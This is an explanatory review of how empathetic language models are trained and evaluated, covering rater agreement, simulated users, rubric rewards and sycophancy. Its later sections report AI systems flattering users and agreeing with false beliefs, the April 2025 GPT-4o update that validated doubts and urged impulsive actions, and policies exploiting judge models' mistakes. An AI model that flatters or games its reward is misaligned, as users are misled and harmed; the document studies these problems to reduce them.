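OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. This figure does not correct for chance agreement, which depends on how often clinicians said "desirable". If each clinician called half the replies desirable, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.42 to 0.54. If each called 80% desirable, kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28.

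OpenAI did not publish the approval rate needed to convert its agreement figure to kappa. The figure therefore does not establish that OpenAI's clinicians agreed more than the communication experts, whose mean weighted kappa on Perceived Empathy was 0.60. The tasks also differed, since the clinicians gave a yes-or-no verdict and the experts used a seven-point scale.

### Later work

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described a system for handling risks that emerge gradually. A model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, and ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation. Specialists in forensic psychology, suicide prevention and self-harm helped decide when to write a note and how long to keep using it. In simulated high-risk cases spread over several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm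 and by 52% for harm to others. For everyday chats, the company instead checked users' preferences and found no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes.

In September OpenAI released a mental health test that covers everyday troubles as well as emergencies. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop the test. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that the experts came from 22 countries and that the test contains 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 53.5% are not acute. For each conversation, two experts independently wrote criteria worth between −10 and 10 points, and a third reviewed them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, then scored the replies. Models have improved, but they still have trouble asking for the right context and judging how urgent a situation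 is.

Independent evidence also supports this view. In August 2026 the nonprofit lab Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviours its automated judges looked for. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69–82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Because models from several developers improved, the result supports expert-defined tests more than it supports OpenAI's training method.

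### Who pays, and whose expertise

Clinicians earned $300 an hour for rating replies in *Can AI Relate* (2024), a study of language models in mental health support. If a clinician compared 20 pairs an hour at that rate, each label would cost $15, and 100,000 would cost $1.5 million. Hiring experts only to test a model is more affordable. USC Viterbi's *Can ChatGPT Be Your Therapist* describes a study in which 100 mental health professionals made 2,000 evaluations of 400 replies, using six criteria that included empathy.

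To reduce the cost, experts usually write only the definition, and others apply it. Sharma and colleagues trained eight crowdworkers by phone for up to an hour each, gave them feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts, and obtained labels for 10,143 exchanges. Kumar and colleagues found that those labels were still less reliable than experts' labels, even on the simple question of whether a reply explores the person's feelings. OpenAI used a language model for most of the marking, which costs even less, but the marks are only as good as the model's application of the experts' criteria.

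Experts bring the assumptions of their training to their judgments. The three experts in the study of judges were two communication professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them, so some of their agreement may reflect a shared school of thought. They also rated only English conversations.

Clinicians can also disagree on principle. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) used interviews to trace their disagreements to three coherent but incompatible outlooks: putting safety first, keeping the person engaged, and starting from the person's culture. An average of their scores would represent none of these outlooks. In response to the job-loss message, for example, a clinician with the first outlook might want to ask about suicidal thoughts, one with the second to keep the user talking, and one with the third to find out what losing a job means in that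 family.

Wider recruitment helps with this, but it doesn't settle which clinician should prevail. A better defence is that people can read a written definition and argue with it. Anyone who thinks Lend an Ear is wrong to penalise advice can point to the line that does so, whereas a reward model trained on lay votes may contain the opposite assumption where nobody can see it. This defence only works if the definition is published. OpenAI's two documents from 2025 describe the taxonomies without reproducing them, while MentalHealthBench is open.

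Another objection is that experts are judging on someone else's behalf. In the Perceived Empathy study, people who had asked for support also rated the replies they received. On the six questions that allowed a comparison, their ratings agreed more with the crowd's (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suggest that politeness may have inflated both the recipients' and the crowd's ratings. Kappa can also be low between a strict rater and a generous one who rank the replies in the same order, and only the order matters for a preference label. To settle the point, researchers would need recipients and experts to choose between the same pairs of replies.

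Sharma and colleagues respond that asking people in distress to rate the support they receive carries ethical risks. They also point to psychotherapy research linking the empathy a therapist expresses to good outcomes. On TalkLife, replies that scored higher on EPITOME tended to receive more positive feedback from the people seeking help.

OpenAI's recent MentalHealthBench gives clinicians more authority than users. According to Diario TI, 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support contributed their views, but only on the non-acute conversations, and the paper treats those views as a complement to clinical judgement, not a replacement for it. Ranking clinical judgement higher is easy to defend in the case of the user who feared the aircraft. But someone who has lost a job can usually tell whether a reply helped, so an expert who wants to overrule that person needs evidence that the reply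 they preferred does harm.

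## The view that simulated users and written rubrics can replace human labels

At every step of reinforcement learning, the model writes new replies that each need a score, and neither lay raters nor experts can score them fast enough. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs of 100 steps, with 32 simulated users per step and four conversations with each user. One run therefore takes 12,800 conversations, nearly all of them with versions of the model that did not exist when the run began. The usual solution is to collect human labels beforehand and train a reward model on them. Supporters of automation would replace those labels too, with a language model that plays the user, a written list of criteria that a language model applies, or both.

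### The case for automation

The simplest argument for this view is that it saves money. If a clinician's comparison costs $15, as estimated above, 3,000 comparisons cost $45,000. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model for empathy on 3,000 messages with a language model as the only judge. Each run took less than six hours on four GPUs and cost less than $30 in fees for the judge.

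Human labels are also noisy, and a reward model may learn the raters' habits instead of the quality developers want. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. This happened in the Echo-N1 project, where WorldPM rewarded replies for being long.

A label usually covers a single reply. A user who has lost a job may want to talk first and hear about severance terms ten minutes later, so a reply about severance could be wrong as an opening but right as the fifth turn. A rater who sees only the first message cannot record this. A simulated user can continue the conversation after either reply, so the developer can score how it ends.

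Models trained on automatic scores, called verifiable rewards, have become much better at mathematics and programming, in some cases without first imitating human solutions. In *RLVER* (July 2025), short for "reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards", Wang, Ma and colleagues tried to repeat this success with empathy.

### How RLVER simulates a user

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) had presented the simulator two months earlier as a way to test chatbots. Both teams worked at Tencent and shared many members.

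To create a character, a language model receives three personality traits, three things the character might say to friends and an age. From these it writes a profile with a name, job, hobbies, habits and manner of speaking. The model then receives an event and a hidden intention, which is what the character really wants from the conversation, and expands them into a detailed background. The background covers what happened, what the character felt at each point, which solutions have already failed and which kinds of reply will raise or lower the character's mood.

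Wang, Ma and colleagues built 500 such scenarios for training, with eight hidden intentions:

| What the user secretly wants the model to do | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Agree that the user is not at fault | 66 |
| Guide the user to reflect on what happened and grow from it | 66 |
| Critically analyse the underlying problems | 66 |
| Empathise deeply instead of simply offering comfort | 64 |
| Listen attentively while the user pours out their feelings | 63 |
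| Help work out why other people acted as they did | 60 |
| Give advice that can really help | 58 |
| Sincerely praise specific things the user did | 57 |

Zhang, Xie and colleagues report that 24.6% of users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong, which matches the sum of the first and last rows.

DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, plays the user. After each reply, it answers a fixed series of questions about what the reply was meant to convey, whether it served the user's hidden intention, and how the user would react. It then rates the change in the user's mood from −10 to +10, and the program adds this rating to an emotion score that runs from 0 to 100. A second prompt produces the user's next message in a tone that suits the new score. The user may hint at the hidden intention but must not reveal it. The user says thank you and leaves when the score reaches 100, and a very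 low score also ends the conversation.

Suppose the user who lost a job starts with a score of 50 and secretly wants someone to listen. Reply A, which asks what part of the meeting stays with them, might raise the score by 8, and Reply B, which gives advice about severance terms, might lower it by 6. If the user wanted useful advice instead, A could lower the score and B could raise it. A crowd's vote would mix the two users' preferences, whereas the simulator scores each reply against one user's wishes. Wang, Ma and colleagues also hope that a wide range of users will make it harder for the model to exploit the quirks of any one of them.

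The conversation lasts up to ten turns, although the paper's list of settings fixes the number at eight. Its reward is

reward = final emotion score / 100

so a conversation that ends at 74 earns 0.74.

### From emotion scores to a trained model

The team trained the model with two algorithms. One was PPO, described earlier. The other, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes several attempts at the same scenario and compares them with one another. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy-R1*, a system for answering long posts from people in distress, give the comparison as

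advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

RLVER's GRPO runs held four conversations per scenario. If their final scores were 30, 50, 60 and 80, the mean would be 55 and the standard deviation 18, so the advantages would be −1.4, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.4. Training makes the replies in the two higher-scoring conversations more likely and those in the other two less likely.

With each algorithm the team trained one version that wrote out its thoughts before every reply and one that replied directly. If a "thinking" version left out its thoughts, it received no reward. All four versions started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba. The team tested them on the Sentient Benchmark, which consists of 100 further scenarios with simulated users, and on standard tests of other abilities:

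| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Users who reached 100 | Users who ended below 10 | Maths | Code | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.3 | 2% | 76% | 77.8 | 26.7 | 70.4 |
| PPO, direct | 61.7 | 24% | 23% | 76.2 | 33.3 | 72.3 |
| PPO, thinking | 79.2 | 42% | 9% | 76.6 | 28.0 | 68.6 |
| GRPO, direct | 68.3 | 26% | 10% | 77.4 | 30.0 | 72.1 |
| GRPO, thinking | 72.0 | 34% | 10% | 75.2 | 29.3 | 69.7 |

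The best version came close to the 79.9 scored by GPT-4o, a far larger model. It lost little on other tests. Its maths score fell by six problems out of 500, and its code score rose slightly. The maths and code results are solid because those tests have answer keys.

The thinking step added 17.5 points with PPO but only 3.7 with GRPO. It also changed the style of support. When a language model rated the PPO versions on five-point scales, it gave the thinking version its highest marks for emotional depth and insight, and the direct version its highest marks for practical solutions. Models trained without the thinking step tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you".

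In the best run, replies grew longer only after the emotion scores had risen, so the models did not simply learn to write more. That run also supports the argument for scoring whole conversations. Early in training, a reply containing advice lowered the user's score by about four points on average. By the end, such replies were still rare, but they raised the score, which suggests that the model had learned when to offer advice.

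The simulated user's temperament made a large difference. In another experiment, the team used stricter users who never revealed what they wanted and responded well to 33% of the support strategies tried on them, compared with 52% for the ordinary users. After training with the strict users, the thinking model scored 66.4 on the benchmark and the direct model only 19.8. Both also did worse than the original models when the test used strict users. The team attributes this to reserved users giving a weak model too little feedback to learn from. That is a reason to train with easier users, but it doesn't show whether real people are more like the easy users or the strict ones.

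### What "verifiable" means here

RLVER's emotion score is verifiable only in the sense that another team with the same model, prompts and settings can reproduce it and read the reasoning behind it. Unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, the score can't be checked for correctness, because the user is simulated and there is no person whose feelings could show whether a conversation deserved 74 or 61. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which builds on RLVER, describes empathetic dialogue as "inherently non-verifiable".

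A simulated score could still be a good estimate of how people would feel. Zhang, Ma and colleagues support this with a correlation of 0.82 between the emotion score and the Barrett-Lennard Relationship Inventory, a counselling research questionnaire about the quality of a relationship. However, no human client filled in the questionnaire. DeepSeek-V3 played the users and wrote their inner thoughts, then acted as judge and rated those thoughts against twelve of the questionnaire's statements. The correlation therefore shows only that DeepSeek-V3's emotion scores are consistent with the thoughts it wrote to go with them.

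DeepSeek-V3 also simulated the user in both training and evaluation. The rise from 13.3 to 79.2 could reflect greater skill at support, greater skill at getting high scores from DeepSeek-V3, or some of each. Huang and colleagues provide a way to separate these explanations, because they retested RLVER with three other models as judges. They also tested it on EQ-Bench 3, which consists of role-play and conversation analysis, and on EMPA, which tracks a simulated user's needs over a whole conversation.

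| Test (base model → RLVER) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient Benchmark | 9.1 → 46.5 | 7.6 → 53.1 | 31.9 → 65.0 |
| EQ-Bench 3 | 42.5 → 44.2 | 43.4 → 44.0 | 32.1 → 32.0 |
| EMPA | 15.4 → 26.1 | 16.0 → 14.7 | 23.0 → 19.2 |

RLVER's gain on the Sentient Benchmark is smaller than the original 66 points but large with every judge, so RLVER learned more than what one model scores highly. The gain mostly disappears on the other two tests. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also found little gain on EQ-Bench 3, where RLVER scored 61.8 and its base model 60.1. Language may explain part of this, since RLVER's training scenarios are in Chinese and EQ-Bench 3 is in English. Still, the results suggest that RLVER became good at one kind of simulated conversation and that much less of this skill carried over to other tests of empathy.

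### Rewards from a written rubric

A simulated user gives an overall reaction, while a rubric breaks the judgement into separate criteria, as a teacher does when marking an essay for argument, evidence and style. EPITOME is a simple rubric. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), researchers first used rubrics to evaluate models. They began using them as training rewards for open-ended tasks after verifiable rewards succeeded in maths and code but could not cover those tasks.

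Gunjal and colleagues give the standard formula. Each criterion j has a weight w and a mark c, which is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it does not:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so replies to different messages are comparable even if their rubrics differ in length. The team gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Each pitfall had a weight of 0.9, which a reply earned by avoiding that mistake.

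A rubric for the message about the lost job might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges how hard the news is (essential) | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Invites the user to say more (important) | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions a useful practical step (optional) | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Avoids judging conduct that the message does not describe (pitfall) | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

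Reply A scores (1.0 + 0.7) / 2.9 = 0.59. It would score 0.90 without the sentence "You did nothing wrong", which loses it the pitfall mark. Training on this rubric would therefore discourage that sentence, but training on an EPITOME total would not.

Reply B earns 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76 and beats A, although most readers would find A warmer. If the first criterion read "Acknowledges how hard the news is without playing it down", Reply B would lose that mark for "it happens to a lot of people". Its score would fall to 1.2 / 2.9 = 0.41, so the four extra words would reverse the result. As with the experts' written definitions, a developer who dislikes the outcome can find the line responsible and change it. But much of the judgement now lies in the wording and the weights, which somebody still has to choose.

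A verifiable reward is a rubric reward with only one criterion. For 17 × 23, the criterion is "The answer is 391", with a weight of 1, so the formula gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A unit test, which runs a program and checks its output, also works as a single criterion. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics extend verifiable rewards to tasks with several criteria. The formula does extend this way, but not every mark is equally certain. A computer can check whether two numbers match, but a language model has to judge whether a reply "acknowledges how hard the news is", and a policy can learn to exploit that model's mistakes.

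### Who has to write the rubric

Gunjal and colleagues tested their method on medicine and science, so their results bear on empathy only indirectly. OpenAI models used a reference answer to write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each question. During training, GPT-4o-mini marked 16 replies to each question. In one version it marked each criterion separately, as in the example above, and in another it read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. The second version did better overall, which suggests that fixed weights can be too rigid, but it is also less transparent.

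The most useful comparison for the automation argument concerns who wrote the rubrics. The team trained models on medical conversations with several kinds of reward and tested them on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a collection for which physicians wrote the marking criteria:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's plain rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
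| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A language model wrote rubrics as useful as people's when it was given a good answer to work from. Those rubrics beat the method of rating against a reference answer by 4.2 points, but the lead fell to 0.3 points when the model wrote rubrics without a good answer. Using one list of general criteria for every question also did worse than writing a rubric for each. Experts may therefore be able to stop writing criteria, provided that they or a trusted source still supply good answers.

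Empathy has no single right answer, but counsellors' replies could serve as reference answers. Yao and colleagues trained their reward model to tell a professional counsellor's reply from generic sentences, replies with the wrong emotion and replies to other posts. A psychology professional reviewed 200 examples of the reasoning they wanted the model to imitate, but no rater had to compare two replies. However, most of the rejected replies are plainly unsuitable, a weakness shared with EmPO.

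### PERM: scoring both sides of the exchange

PERM, published in January 2026, combines rubrics with a simulated user's reaction. It draws on psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard's 1981 theory of empathy as a cycle in which a supporter takes in what another person feels and expresses that understanding, and the other person then perceives it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that most rewards measure only one side of this exchange. A reward for warm wording can produce stock phrases, while a reward for the user's reaction can produce useful but cold advice.

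The model in training first writes an analysis of the user's state and then a reply. GPT-4o-mini scores the analysis for how well it understands the user (resonation). It scores the reply for how well it conveys that understanding (expression) and, from the user's side, for how supported the user would feel (reception). Each mark from 1 to 5 is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the three are combined as a harmonic mean:

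empathy reward = 3 / (1/resonation + 1/expression + 1/reception)

A single low score lowers a harmonic mean more than it lowers an ordinary average. If resonation and expression are both 0.75 and reception is 0.25, the ordinary average is 0.58 and the harmonic mean is 0.45. A model therefore gains little from beautiful wording that doesn't move the user.

GPT-4o-mini also scores the exchange as a bystander, on clarity, accuracy and the absence of flattery or repetition. The training reward drops by half the gap between this score and a perfect 1. In the example, a bystander score of 0.75 would reduce the reward from 0.45 to 0.325. When the team removed this penalty, the model's score for warmth rose from 12.7 to 13.1 out of 20, but its overall score on EQ-Bench 3 fell from 66.6 to 64.9. With a weak penalty or none, the model drifted towards ingratiating replies that did little to solve the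 problem, even though the empathy reward took both sides into account.

The full PERM method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 60.1 to 66.6 on EQ-Bench 3, well above RLVER's 61.8. A general-purpose reward model brought the same base model to 62.3. Training the base model to imitate the human replies in EmpatheticDialogues lowered its score to 38.2, which fits the poor ratings those replies received in the EmPO study. PERM also improved two other base models, though the stronger one gained only 2.6 points.

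These scores come from language models, but the team also asked 68 people to choose between pairs of replies without knowing which model wrote them. For empathy, they preferred PERM to the base model in 62.5% of comparisons on everyday messages from EmpatheticDialogues and 68.8% on the harder scenarios from EQ-Bench 3. They preferred PERM to the model trained with the general-purpose reward model in 66.7% of comparisons on the harder scenarios, but in exactly 50% on the everyday messages. So people did notice the improvement, but for everyday messages a reward model built on ordinary preference data was just as good.

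PERM used no human preference labels of its own. Its human-written material was the opening messages from EmpatheticDialogues, to which GPT-4o added a profile and a fuller scenario. It needs few resources partly because it trained on single replies and gave up the scoring of whole conversations that makes simulated users attractive.

### CARE: a new rubric for every turn

RLVER scores a conversation by how it ends, which makes it hard to tell which replies helped. *MICA* (2026) instead rewards each reply separately. It represents a simulated user's unmet needs as a point in three dimensions, where the origin means that no needs remain. A reply is rewarded for moving the point closer to the origin. Suppose a good reply reduces the distance from 10 to 7, and later a clumsy one raises it from 3 to 4. If the reward depended only on the distance left, the clumsy reply would score better, because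 4 is less than 7. Rewarding the change gives +3 to the good reply and −1 to the clumsy one.

MICA applies the same standard at every turn. Huang and colleagues argue that the standard should change during a conversation, because a user may need reassurance first, then help to understand the situation, and later a plan. In their method, CARE (Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution, published in September 2026), a rubric generator model reads the conversation before each reply and writes a new rubric. Every rubric has three parts: cognitive empathy (understanding the situation), affective empathy (acknowledging feelings) and proactive empathy (helping the user move forward). The parts' weights add up to 1, and both the weights and the detailed criteria can change every turn.

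In one example a user is frustrated by a leaking pipe and a brother who will not help. The generator gives proactive empathy a weight of 0.45, cognitive 0.30 and affective 0.25. The judge's average marks for the reply are 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5 out of 5, so its weighted score is

0.45 × 3.5 + 0.30 × 3.5 + 0.25 × 2.5 = 3.25

For a parent who blames themselves for a son's withdrawal, the generator instead gives affective empathy a weight of 0.45 and proactive empathy 0.25. The same marks would then produce a score of 3.05, because the reply's weakness would count for more.

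CARE relies on human labels more openly than the other systems. Its rubric generator first learns from 1,500 rubrics that DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote for existing support conversations. It then learns from 2,800 pairs of replies to real users' conversations, with three human judgements on each pair. In this second stage, the generator gets a higher reward when its rubric favours the reply that most annotators preferred. A smaller reward encourages it to give the most weight to the kind of support that the preferred reply mainly offers.

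Before that second stage, the generator prioritized cognitive empathy at almost every turn. Afterwards, it prioritized affective empathy early in a conversation and cognitive empathy from about the eighth turn. The model scored 28.2 on the Sentient Benchmark when trained with the first-stage generator and 91.4 when trained with the finished one. The human preferences probably explain much of this improvement, although the reward for matching weights to the kind of support changed at the same time.

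On 166 unseen pairs, the finished generator's rubrics favoured the reply people preferred 59.4% of the time and the other reply 29.1% of the time, with ties in the rest. Despite these disagreements, using the rubrics as a reward brought the model close to the top of an automatic benchmark.

Huang and colleagues also ran a blind test in which fifteen annotators with a background in psychology read conversations and chose among replies from CARE, MICA and RLVER. Excluding ties, they chose CARE's reply 224 times (51.5%), RLVER's 107 times and MICA's 104 times. CARE's share is well above the third expected by chance, so the annotators confirmed that it was the best of the three, but not the order of the other two. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, MICA scored 79.0 on the Sentient Benchmark and RLVER 46.5, yet the annotators chose their replies about equally often. Part of the reason may be that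 the annotators judged single replies, while the benchmark scores whole conversations.

CARE performed best of these systems in both automatic and human tests, and it also used the most human preference labels. It needed only a small number, 2,800 pairs, and its generator can then write rubrics for any number of conversations. An ordinary reward model can also apply what it learns from a limited set of labels to new conversations, but CARE adds a written reason for each score, which a developer can read and dispute.

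## The view that raters' approval is the wrong target

Critics argue that approval is the wrong target for training, whether it comes from lay raters, experts or simulated users. People tend to favour replies that agree with the user. A reward model learns this tendency from their labels, and optimisation strengthens it.

Suppose the user who lost a job writes that evening, "I'm just going to sign the severance papers. They're all the same anyway." That belief is false, since terms vary and people can often negotiate them. One reply agrees, "That makes sense. You've had enough for one day, so get it over with." Another sympathises but suggests reading the papers first. The agreeing reply may feel kinder, but the rater will not see whether the user later regrets signing.

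If 62% of raters choose the reply that agrees with the user, hiring ten times as many raters will only measure that percentage more precisely. Agreement statistics won't reveal a taste that raters share either, a point that *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes about biases from shared working conditions. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that no amount of preference data can solve the problem. Labels omit the raters' reasons, but a reward model can still learn from them to reward agreement with the user, because agreement is a simple surface feature.

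### Early evidence

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this agreement. These first measurements therefore did not clearly show that preference training was the cause.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether preference labels contribute to sycophancy. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's early preference data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was among the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred. But raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

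The team then wrote replies to 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, so the experiment measures how raters respond to very persuasive flattery, which is rare in ordinary replies.

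Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Picking the best of up to 32 drafts made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, whereas reinforcement learning made it more likely to praise arguments that the user liked. A theory of sycophancy therefore has to explain why optimising against the same reward model can either reduce or increase it.

### How optimisation enlarges a bias

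Shapira and colleagues provide such a theory. They consider messages that reveal a false belief and give each possible reply y a value A(y), which is 1 if the reply endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. As explained earlier, ideal training multiplies the base model's probability of each reply by exp(β × r(y)) and divides by Z. Averaging A over the trained model's replies, and subtracting its average over the base model's, gives

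change in the share of agreeing replies = Cov(A, exp(β × r)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base model's replies. It is positive if agreeing replies tend to have larger weights exp(β × r) than correcting ones. The same equation holds for any other behaviour that a developer can score, such as giving unsolicited advice. When the behaviour is either present or absent, the covariance simplifies to

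Cov(A, exp(β × r)) = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀)

Here p is the share of the base model's replies that agree, m₁ is the average weight of those replies, and m₀ is the average weight of the correcting ones.

Say that 30% of the base model's replies agree with the user about the severance papers, that these earn 0.5 more reward than the others, and that β = 2. With the correcting replies' reward set to 0, the weights are exp(2 × 0.5) = 2.72 and 1. Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.52, so

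change = 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) / 1.52 ≈ 0.24

The share of replies that agree with the user rather than correct them rises from 30% to about 54%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.5 means that 62% of raters preferred agreement. If 62% had preferred the correction, the share of agreeing replies would have fallen to 14%.

The condition is simpler when optimisation is weak. For small β, exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r and Z is close to 1. The constant 1 does not affect a covariance, which leaves

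change ≈ β × Cov(A, r) = β × p × (1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

Since β and p × (1 − p) are positive, agreement increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones, and decreases if they score lower. At β = 0.1, the share of agreeing replies in the example rises by about one percentage point.

Under stronger optimisation, average scores can be a poor guide to which kind of reply becomes more common, because the exponential magnifies the highest scores. Suppose that every agreeing reply earns 1, nine corrections in ten earn 0, and the tenth earns 5. Corrections then average only 0.5. At β = 0.1 the share of agreeing replies rises from 30% to 31%, but at β = 1 it falls to 7% because the highest-scoring corrections become much more common. A few agreeing replies with very high scores could have the opposite effect.

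The factor p × (1 − p) also explains why training barely changes a base model that almost never agrees. The factor is 0.21 when 30% of replies agree but only about 0.01 when 1% do. With the original reward gap of 0.5 and β = 2, training would raise a 1% share to 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model confident in its own knowledge is effectively protected. But at β = 10, the same gap would raise the share from 1% to 60%.

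### How labels create the reward gap

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues measure labeller bias by using the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the votes on each such pair into a score difference, then averaging the results. They prove that this average equals the reward gap if the formula describes raters correctly and labels are unlimited. If the formula fits only roughly, a positive average that is large enough compared with the error still guarantees a positive gap.

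Agreeing replies can win a majority of votes and still have a lower average reward than corrections. If they get 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, where the endorsement is appalling, they win 54% of votes overall. Yet their average reward is 0.09 lower than that of the corrections, because the large loss in the tenth pair lowers the average more than the nine small wins raise it.

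This bias need not favour any particular opinion. Raters might reward responses that agree with the user, whether the user trusts or distrusts vaccines, so a dataset that covers both sides equally can still teach a model to agree with whoever is asking.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because agreement can sound more supportive and because raters who share the user's misconception will take the correction for a mistake. They therefore conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message also labels the replies. If they are right, this is a problem for the view that recipients should judge the replies.

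### Tests with real reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the reward gap is, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each, a language model wrote 64 replies under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the replies written to support the user scored higher on average. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer.

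A different model then drafted several replies to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. Drawing more drafts made the chosen reply more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

The direction of change fits the theory well, but the 30–40% figure is less certain. The instruction to support the user may also have made replies more encouraging or less hedged, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Not every agreement was harmful, since one prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The questions also tested factual knowledge, so the figure may not apply to conversations about someone's bad day.

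### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. On messages that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty from every agreeing reply:

corrected reward = r − λ × A, where λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

In the severance example, λ = ½ × ln(2.72) = 0.5. This penalty cancels the reward gap and returns the share of agreeing replies to 30%. If ordinary training would reduce agreement anyway, λ is zero. Among all policies that agree no more often than the base model, the penalized policy is the closest in Kullback–Leibler divergence to the one ordinary training would produce. The penalty does not change the relative odds of two correcting replies, so the model can still learn from raters which correction is kinder.

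The penalty stops training from increasing agreement but leaves the base model's 30% in place. Computing a separate λ for every message would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single value for all messages. They did not test the method, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty. They detected sycophancy with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input.

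The penalty would be harder to use in emotional conversations. A developer can establish that severance terms differ, but nobody can tell from the first message about the job loss whether replying "You did nothing wrong" endorses a false belief. A crude detector might also misclassify "No wonder you keep going back over it" as agreement, and the penalty would then discourage the acknowledgement that makes the reply empathic.

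### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company saw that something was wrong by Sunday 27 April and changed the model's system prompt late that day to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

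The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the clicks probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave the simpler explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

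OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of its users made matters worse in some cases. Later research makes this plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before messages designed to invite agreement. With the profile added, all 14 models they tested agreed more often when they should have corrected or questioned the user. The average increase was 7 percentage points.

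Testing before the release missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, but none that could delay a launch measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the positive results from users. This testing failure supports the critics more directly than the training error does, because the trial relied on users' ratings, preferences and usage, and a model that had learned to win approval could be expected to pass it.

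The episode is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up signal itself, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only that signal.

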